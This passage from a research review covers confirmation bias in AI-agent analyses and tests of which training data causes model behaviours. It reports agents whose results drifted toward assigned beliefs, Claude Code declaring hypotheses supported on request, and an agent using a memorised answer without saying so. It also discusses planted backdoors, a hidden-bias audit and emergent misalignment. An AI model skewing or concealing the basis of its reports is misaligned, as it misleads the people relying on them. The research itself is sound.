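*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to the same data, in rounds of ten, and chose one to report. The reported effects differed in the direction of the assigned beliefs, even when the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real effect. The two sides' results were nearly the same in the first round but diverged in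 later rounds, and the choice of which model to report increased the difference. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the reports, so careful reading of the finished analysis would usually not have revealed the bias.

Other studies found weaker effects. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents 20 times each on a similar question. A stated anti-immigration view changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also reports that prior expectations had a modest effect compared with stronger prompts. Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick one result out of 100, which may have given preference more influence.

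An explicit request had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for supporting results, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90 percent of runs instead of 10, although its estimates hardly changed. If labeling works the same way, asking an explainer to "find the features that explain the model's cruelty" could do much more harm than just mentioning the behavior, which may do little.

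An agent may also expect a particular answer because that answer was in its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on parts of a small model and explains what those parts do. Claude could already recite the published explanation of the Mary and John task, including the individual attention heads, but didn't mention that it knew the explanation while it worked.

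Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly permuted ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 percent of the results were permuted, so the agent did use the evidence. Below that level, its accuracy barely fell, either because it remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

### Where expectation enters an attribution study

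An analyst's expectations affect the analysis as soon as they choose a behavior to explain. An analyst trying to explain why a model became "evil" will look for evil themes in the training data, and may not notice that the model's answers also became shorter and more assertive, which would suggest a cause in the style of the data.

Confirmation bias can also affect the features themselves. Researchers who don't get the features they expected from an SAE can change the settings or the training texts and try again. If they repeat this until the features look right, they are informally supervising the SAE, even if they later present the features as discoveries.

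Analysts then choose which features to study. To track sycophancy in three models, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) searched Neuronpedia for "sycophantic" and kept the 50 features per model whose descriptions fit best. This is a practical way to start, and features chosen by label did far better than random ones in Vetter and colleagues' work. But this search will miss a feature that drives sycophancy if it is labeled "polite openings", and any feature wrongly labeled "sycophantic" will count as evidence.

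It is easy to dismiss evidence that doesn't fit a favored explanation. Two of Miao and colleagues' agents found almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as a finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and kept adjusting. Similarly, an analyst who finds recipes in a group labeled "manipulation" may dismiss them as noise. But if the feature actually responds to sentences that tell the reader what to do, the recipes could be the best clue in the group.

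Expectation also affects when analysts stop. In Yang's records that contained a real effect, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about one more command after its first correct analysis when the exposure was alcohol, and more than four when it was the vaccine. An attribution analyst might similarly stop at the first list of labels that makes sense, but try another layer or SAE if the list looks odd.

### When prior knowledge is evidence

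One could reply that expectations are often well founded. Flattering answers in the training data are a more likely cause of flattery than weather reports, and an analyst who ignored this would waste time on absurd hypotheses. In *AuditBench* (2026), suggestive features helped an AI investigator find a model's hidden bias against AI regulation specifically. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without SAE features and in 8 of 16 with them. It got the idea of where to look from features related to AI governance, then checked the idea by questioning the model about AI policy.

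The reply is right about choosing what to test. It is also right about weighing the result, provided that the prior knowledge comes from somewhere other than the documents under study and the analyst counts it only once. Suppose an analyst gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, that a group is about flattery. They then read ten ambiguous documents that would be equally likely if the group were about something else. These documents should leave the odds at 4 to 1. But if the analyst reads each one as flattery because they expect flattery, and lets each multiply the odds by 1.5, the odds become

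$$4 \times 1.5^{10} \approx 231$$

to 1, or more than 99.5 percent. The analyst has learned nothing from the documents and is now almost certain.

Drawing on Yang's reversed records, analysts can look for this bias by asking whether they would have accepted the same documents, with the same number of exceptions, as support for a label they found implausible.

### Blinding, decoys, predictions and rival labels

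In blind labeling, the labeler doesn't know the behavior or which groups ranked high. This keeps the behavior from biasing the labels, though the labels can still be wrong for other reasons. Labels from a public catalogue are already blind in this sense. Neuronpedia's explainer produced the label about slavery without any information about Kowal and colleagues' question on revenge, so expectation could only affect how people read the list. Writing new labels from the training data can make them more accurate, but the behavior can then bias them unless the analyst keeps it out of the prompt.

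*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) prompts an agent to summarize its results without being influenced by its earlier hypotheses. This is a weaker form of blinding than withholding those hypotheses, since the agent may not be able to ignore what it has already read.

An explainer can also guess a label from the general subject of the texts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, models that describe another model's activations provide no information they couldn't get from the input text. A simple check is to give the explainer the same texts without marking where the feature is active. If it writes the same label, the label may have little to do with the feature.

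Like shuffled influence scores, decoy groups test whether the labels fit the behavior. An analyst could mix the labels of the five most influential groups with those of five groups of similar size but average influence, then ask someone who hasn't seen the ranking to pick the five that best explain the behavior. Random guessing would identify all five about once in 252 tries, and at least four about 10 percent of the time. The decoys have to come from the same dataset, because in a dataset full of conspiracy theories, even groups with average influence may have sinister labels.

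Writing predictions down in advance prevents people from reinterpreting a failure as a success. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes preregistration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before data collection. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features, fixed its prediction and decision rule before anyone inspected the measurements, and reported that the result was the reverse of the prediction. For a concept explanation, the prediction should also specify a result that would count against the label, because a vague prediction such as "the group affects flattery" is compatible with almost any label.

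Considering rival labels helps with the problem in Wason's task, where people test only one idea, but listing alternatives may not be enough. Haklay and colleagues' agent stated three to five hypotheses in every round, yet matched the published explanations about as well as a simpler system that wrote its explanation in one pass. Alternatives become useful when they lead to different predictions. For example, the labels "slavery and race relations" and "opinionated assertions" lead to different predictions for strong opinions about something other than race.

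## Testing a concept explanation by changing the data and retraining

A retraining test checks directly whether a group of training documents caused a behavior. Researchers remove or alter the group, train the model again from the same starting point, and measure the behavior in the new model. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines a group's influence in this way, as the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained without the group. If $B(D)$ is how often a model trained on the data $D$ shows the behavior, removing the group $G$ has the effect

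$$\Delta(G) = B(D) - B(D \setminus G)$$

The test needs controls, and even a clear result can leave open which property of the group mattered.

### What to compare the retrained model with

The main control is to remove an equally large random group $R$ and measure $\Delta(G) - \Delta(R)$. In one of Rosser and Lee's experiments, removing the half of the data with the highest influence scores lowered the rate of misaligned answers by about a third, from 18.72 to 12.15 percent. Removing a random half lowered it to 13.94 percent, so choosing by influence score lowered the rate by only 1.79 points more than choosing at random.

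Two training runs on the same data give slightly different models, because the initial values of new parameters and the order of the data are random. Suppose the measured rate of a behavior varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. Averaging 12 runs on each side reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1.2 points. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 12 models for every filter they tested, combining four initializations with three data orders.

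Pairing the runs makes the comparison more precise. If each filtered run shares its seed with an unfiltered run and their results have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference drops from 4.2 to 1.9 points. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution methods, used closely paired runs to measure the effects of single examples. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for 2,550 runs in total. All runs with the same seed had the same initialization and data order. The batch with the missing example had seven examples instead of eight, so the later batches stayed the same.

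A smaller dataset usually also means fewer training steps. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number of steps constant, and this made almost no difference to their results.

The retrained model also has to work as an assistant. A model that can't give coherent answers won't flatter users either, so a drop in flattery alone doesn't show that the filter worked. Rosser and Lee found such a case when they used a probe to find data that makes a model bring up ethical frameworks. Removing this data seemed to work unusually well, but the new model also behaved like the model before fine-tuning on every other measure, so the training had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant.

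### Seven habits of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee wanted to know whether developers can remove an unwanted habit by filtering the fine-tuning data. They took OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, and gave it a cheap version of its usual supervised fine-tuning, with 25,000 examples. Then they chose seven behaviors on which the fine-tuned model differed from the earlier one:

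- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- bringing up ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They wrote 100 test questions for each behavior and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. To find the responsible data, they ranked all 25,000 examples with probes, influence functions, changes in activations during fine-tuning, and a judge model that read every example. For each ranking, they removed the top 10 percent, retrained, and compared the result with random removal, then repeated the test with the top 25 percent.

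Filtering clearly reduced only one behavior, refusal. For the other six, the filters did little or no better than random removal. A rate near 50 percent measured on 100 answers has a standard error of 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But it would have detected a behavior disappearing, which Rosser and Lee had expected to happen after removing 5 or 10 percent of the data.

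The result for "your feelings are valid" is perhaps the most surprising. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 examples, and the retrained model still produced the phrase as often as before. But the filters may have missed some of those 50. The judge's instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, so it could have ranked some of them low. Deleting exactly those 50 would be a simple further test.

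To test bold text, the researchers kept the training examples but deleted every double asterisk, the code for bold, and retrained the model. The new model used bold in just as many of its answers. An analyst who found a group of examples accurately labeled "bold formatting" could easily have concluded that the bold text in them caused the model to use bold, which would have been wrong for this stage of training.

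Rosser and Lee also trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone. It still became more liberal and more likely to present both sides, although coding problems have little to do with politics. Training only on reasoning and science problems had a similar effect. Bold text and validation of feelings increased less than with the full data, and refusal didn't increase at all.

To test refusal by addition, the researchers took the 25 percent of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusal returned, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10 percent. The removal and addition results therefore both indicate that these examples matter. The right control for the addition would be to add a random quarter of the full dataset, which might also have restored some refusal because the coding data contains few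 ordinary conversations.

### A planted fault that filtering removes

These failures may occur because the ranking methods don't work. Rosser and Lee tested this by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove, retrained the model without them, and then used GPT-4o to judge 100 answers to each of eight questions.

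| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The probe and the judge clearly work on this mixture. The influence function's advantage over random removal could be chance, because sampling the answers alone gives it a standard error of about 1.7 points. The influence function also removed more financial examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, so the harmful examples apparently didn't all contribute equally.

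Planted faults are an easy test, because one small and distinctive source produces the whole behavior. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plant faults in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* because in real datasets no one knows which examples caused a behavior, so a method's results can't be checked. In their experiments with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off a chosen response, the response rate was 0 percent in models trained on clean data and above 99 percent in models trained on the poisoned data. Finding the poisoned examples is a useful test of a method, but it can't show whether a behavior that arose in ordinary training was caused by a small group of examples at all.

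### Already an assistant before fine-tuning?

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviors were present before fine-tuning, as parts of one or more assistant personas. On this view, fine-tuning mainly moves the model into the role of an assistant, and the behaviors are part of that role. Almost any data that looks like an assistant's work, including coding problems, would have this effect. Removing the examples that display a particular behavior would then make little difference, because the rest of the data would still move the model into the role.

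Some evidence supports this. OLMo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens of material that included instructions and worked reasoning, some of it from a collection that also went into the fine-tuning data. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, its behavior moved toward that of the fine-tuned model. This closed the whole gap for some habits, but a sizable gap remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal.

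They also fine-tuned the model from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model for the two behaviors they tried, especially for validation of feelings when 10 percent of the data was removed. The persona hypothesis would predict this, since the model had seen less assistant-like text. But models that scored lower on the behaviors often also scored lower as assistants, so part of the gain may have come from making the model a worse assistant.

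The hypothesis doesn't explain why filtering the mid-trained model's data failed to stop it from validating feelings, a habit that Rosser and Lee think it learned from fine-tuning. They also consider the possibility that the fine-tuning data does teach these behaviors but each of the examples contributes only a little. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

The training setup is another reason for caution, since Rosser and Lee used LoRA and a 1 percent sample of the fine-tuning data. Their model gave a usable, in-role answer only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published OLMo 3 and 14.5 percent for the mid-trained model. This short run only had time to bring out habits the model already had. Full training could also teach new habits, and filtering might affect those differently.

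### Preference data for OLMo 2

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri at Goodfire had much more success with OLMo 2 7B. After preference training with DPO, this model complied with some harmful requests it used to refuse, a behavior nobody had planted. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the 378,000 preference pairs with the probe method described earlier, and also with a judge model and a gradient-based method. They changed the data, repeated the DPO stage, and tested the new model on 120 prompts they hadn't used to build the probe.

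Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8 percent of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63 percent relative to the original model. Random removal and the other two rankings reduced them less. With the smallest removals, however, the judge and the gradient-based method did better than the probe, so the best ranking depends on the amount of data removed.

In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri therefore also swapped the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs, which reduced harmful answers by 78 percent. Swapping should have a larger effect than removing the pairs, because it trains the model to prefer the answers that were originally rejected.

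The swap is also better evidence about the explanation. It keeps the same prompts and answers and changes only which answer the training favors, so the mere presence of harmful topics can't account for the change in behavior. But if the complying answers were also longer or livelier than the refusals, the swap reverses the preference for those traits too.

Both filtering and swapping made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse. Scores on math problems and instruction following stayed about the same after filtering, while swapping lowered the math score slightly.

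The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from removing data by its origin. Twenty language models had written the answers, and Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair that contained an answer from any of four of them. Each of their four ranking methods picked a different set of four models. The 84 percent appears to be the result for the best of these sets, so it probably overstates the typical reduction a little. Xiao and Aranguri may also have removed much more data here than in the other tests. If all 20 models had appeared equally often, about 37 percent of the pairs would contain an answer from at least one of any four models. Dropping four models at random would show how much of the reduction depends on the choice of models.

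They also ran the same comparison on a sample of ordinary user prompts and clustered the results, to see whether they could discover such behaviors without knowing them in advance. Some clusters reflected changes in formatting or wordier greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterward. The accepted training answers were compliant in one of these clusters but were refusals in the other, even though the model learned to comply in both.

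A label such as "harmful requests" would fit both clusters and hide their opposite effects, as in the earlier example of documents about flattery. A label for preference data therefore has to include which answer the training favored as well as the topic.

### Data that is harmful by design

Kowal and colleagues ran their removal tests on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned: political opinions, medical advice, code and math solutions. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the "evil" score of Qwen2.5-7B, and training on only the top 10 to 20 percent often produced a higher score than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the score was near 1 percent with the full dataset and about ten times as high with only the selected examples.

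The faster scores were less reliable. They worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but sometimes failed to find the harmful examples among the math solutions, perhaps because a wrong sum barely changes the dot product with a direction for "evil".

To remove data by concept, Kowal and colleagues deleted whole SAE groups, starting with the most influential, until they had removed a chosen share of the Misaligned Opinions data. Concept Influence had its largest advantage over ordinary influence functions when they removed 25 to 80 percent of the data. When they removed more than half, its groups also contained more of the misaligned examples. The advantage could therefore come just from separating the two halves of the dataset better. The test provides little evidence about any single top-ranked concept, such as the one labeled with slavery and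 race relations.

Another experiment used a real dataset, the Open Assistant conversations, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the dot product ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is a good result for the developer, but using it as evidence about what caused the harm requires a comparison with a random 5 percent, because a model trained on so little data may stay closer to its original evil score whichever examples are chosen.

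Paulo and colleagues tested whether some harmful examples do more harm than others. Their three datasets contain only bad advice, about cars, careers or education. After training on the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing a random 20 percent of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20 percent lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. Because the experiment used 12 runs per filter and a random control, it provides unusually good evidence that the influence scores reflect a real difference between examples.

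Training on a random 5 percent of the data, about 300 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did. This explains why removing even the worst fifth of the data had such a limited effect.

### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they differ in how much of the behavior was present before the training stage in question and in how many of the remaining examples could still produce it.

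A simple invented model shows how much the second point matters. Suppose $n$ relevant examples bring a behavior to a share $n/(n+100)$ of its maximum. With 5,000 examples, the behavior reaches 98 percent of its maximum, and removing four-fifths of them lowers it to 91 percent. With 150 examples, it reaches 60 percent, and removing the same fraction lowers it to 23 percent. A filter of the same quality therefore looks useless in the first dataset and effective in the second.

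The OLMo 2 model refused the requests before DPO, so complying was new, and many preference pairs directly compared complying with refusing. A filter that removed 8 percent of the pairs could therefore remove much of the cause. Most of OLMo 3's habits probably existed before fine-tuning, and most assistant-like data may have been enough to bring them out. In the planted mixtures, a filter could find nearly all of the harmful half, and the harmless half helped keep the model well behaved.

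In both OLMo studies, the behavior that responded to filtering was refusal. This might be a coincidence. Refusal might also depend more than other habits on explicit examples, since coding data alone didn't teach it. If so, the success with OLMo 2 may not carry over to traits such as flattery or political leaning, and it would be too early to conclude from either study that filtering generally works or fails.

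### When removal fails but the group would be enough

A group can be able to cause a behavior by itself even though removing it changes almost nothing. Take two groups, A and B, that teach the same habit, with these invented results:

| Training data | Answers that show the habit |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 5% |
| A only | 60% |
| B only | 60% |
| Both | 62% |

Removing A from the full data lowers the habit by 2 points, and so does removing B. An analyst who removed them one at a time would probably conclude that neither causes the habit. But adding A to data that contains neither raises the habit by 55 points.

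Both numbers are valid, because removal tests whether the group is necessary for the behavior when all the other data is present, while addition tests whether the group is sufficient when the other sources are missing. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each group's effect over both possible orders of adding the groups, which gives each group 28.5 points. With ten groups, however, there are 1,024 possible combinations to train on, so an exact calculation is rarely practical.

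Redundancy also makes the right documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, varied how many documents stated each fact, and measured the share of the correct documents that a method placed at the top of its ranking. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a popular method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for an influence function. Adding documents that merely looked like the test questions brought TRAK's share close to zero.

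If removing a group of documents and retraining the model doesn't eliminate the behavior, the analyst may have removed the wrong documents, other documents may teach the same behavior, or this stage of training may not have taught it. Adding the group to data that doesn't produce the behavior helps to tell these explanations apart, provided that the analyst also tests a random addition of the same size as a control. Even a clear positive result shows only that the group can cause the behavior, since other data may have been the main cause in the original mixture.

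Rewriting the documents is a stronger intervention than removing them. In the earlier case of Gemini's confusion about dates, replacing certain answers worked, but dropping the prompts did not. Google DeepMind used 10,000 prompts, with answers from either another Gemini model or the models behind OLMo's original data. Only 734 of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date, but Gemini answers to just these were enough to cause the confusion. When the researchers dropped these prompts, the remaining Gemini answers apparently still caused it, whereas replacement answers taught the model something else.

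Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which compared interventions on the same examples in four models. They used influence functions to select examples, 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data, that seemed to affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in these examples changed the behavior strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

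Rewriting training examples is good for finding out where an intervention will work. It is weaker evidence of what the original examples did, because the model also learns from the new answers. If a developer replaces 500 recipes with 500 polite refusals and the model starts refusing more, this doesn't show that the recipes had been making refusals less frequent. Luo and colleagues accept this limit, and in these experiments they use influence scores only to decide which examples to rewrite.

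### Separating the concept from the style

If removing a group of examples changes the model's behavior as expected, that is evidence that the group affects the behavior, but it doesn't show that the group's label is correct. In Paulo and colleagues' study, training on the influential examples caused more misalignment, and nobody knows why. A judge model rated the examples for properties such as wrongness, potential harm and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the model less than choosing it by influence did.

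The influential examples also differed between models. For career and education advice, the scores of two models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A label such as "overconfident advice" describes only the text, so it can't explain why the same text influences one model and not another.

To test a label, researchers have to change the property it names while keeping the rest of the documents as similar as possible. Suppose that, in the earlier example, removing the answers that are both flattering and chatty makes a model flatter its users less. Researchers can write four versions of the same 1,000 answers (flattering and chatty, flattering and dry, frank and chatty, frank and dry) and train a model on each version, leaving all the other data unchanged. The table gives invented rates of flattery in the resulting models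 under three possible explanations.

| Version of the answers | Flattery is the cause | Chattiness is the cause | The effect needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and chatty | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Flattering and dry | 38% | 14% | 12% |
| Frank and chatty | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| Frank and dry | 8% | 8% | 8% |

If a model trained without the group flatters users 8 percent of the time, the removal test gives the same drop from 42 to 8 percent in all three columns. The two mixed versions are what separates the explanations. Write $y$ for the rate, with FC for flattering and chatty, FD for flattering and dry, HC for frank (honest) and chatty, and HD for frank and dry. The effect of the concept is the average change from making the answers flattering:

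$$\text{concept effect} = \frac{(y_{FC} - y_{HC}) + (y_{FD} - y_{HD})}{2}$$

The effect of style is the average change from making them chatty:

$$\text{style effect} = \frac{(y_{FC} - y_{FD}) + (y_{HC} - y_{HD})}{2}$$

In the first column, the concept effect is 30 points and the style effect is 4. In the second, they are 6 and 28. In the third, both are 17, which would be misleading without the interaction:

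$$\text{interaction} = y_{FC} - y_{FD} - y_{HC} + y_{HD}$$

The interaction is zero in the first two columns and 26 points in the third, where flattery has a large effect only when the tone is chatty. If the rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, four runs per version give a standard error of 1.5 points for the concept and style effects and 3 points for the interaction. That takes 16 training runs, which is feasible for a small fine-tuning experiment but not for pretraining.

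Rewriting can introduce unintended differences between the versions. If people wrote the original and a language model writes the other three, the versions also differ in who wrote them. The same model should therefore rewrite all four, including the version that keeps both properties. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should then check that the dry answers are as flattering as the chatty ones, because a rewriter that removes exclamation marks may also tone down the praise. The versions should also be checked for differences in length.

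Measuring the behavior with a judge model can introduce a similar error. The judge may rate a chatty answer as more flattering than a dry one that contains the same praise. Chatty training data would then seem to cause flattery even if it only changed the model's tone. Having the judge score a neutral paraphrase of each answer would reduce this problem.

Researchers have already built parts of such a design. In their fine-tuning tests, Vetter and colleagues varied the theme of the documents separately from who wrote them. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the interactive version of Matlin and colleagues' study, divides the corpus by 24 formats as well as 24 topics, so one can compare the influence of the same topic in different formats, for example news articles and forum posts. This comparison doesn't require rewriting any documents, but news articles and forum posts on the same topic still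 differ in who wrote them, their quality and what they say. Sorting documents this way can suggest which property matters, and a smaller experiment with rewritten documents could then test it.
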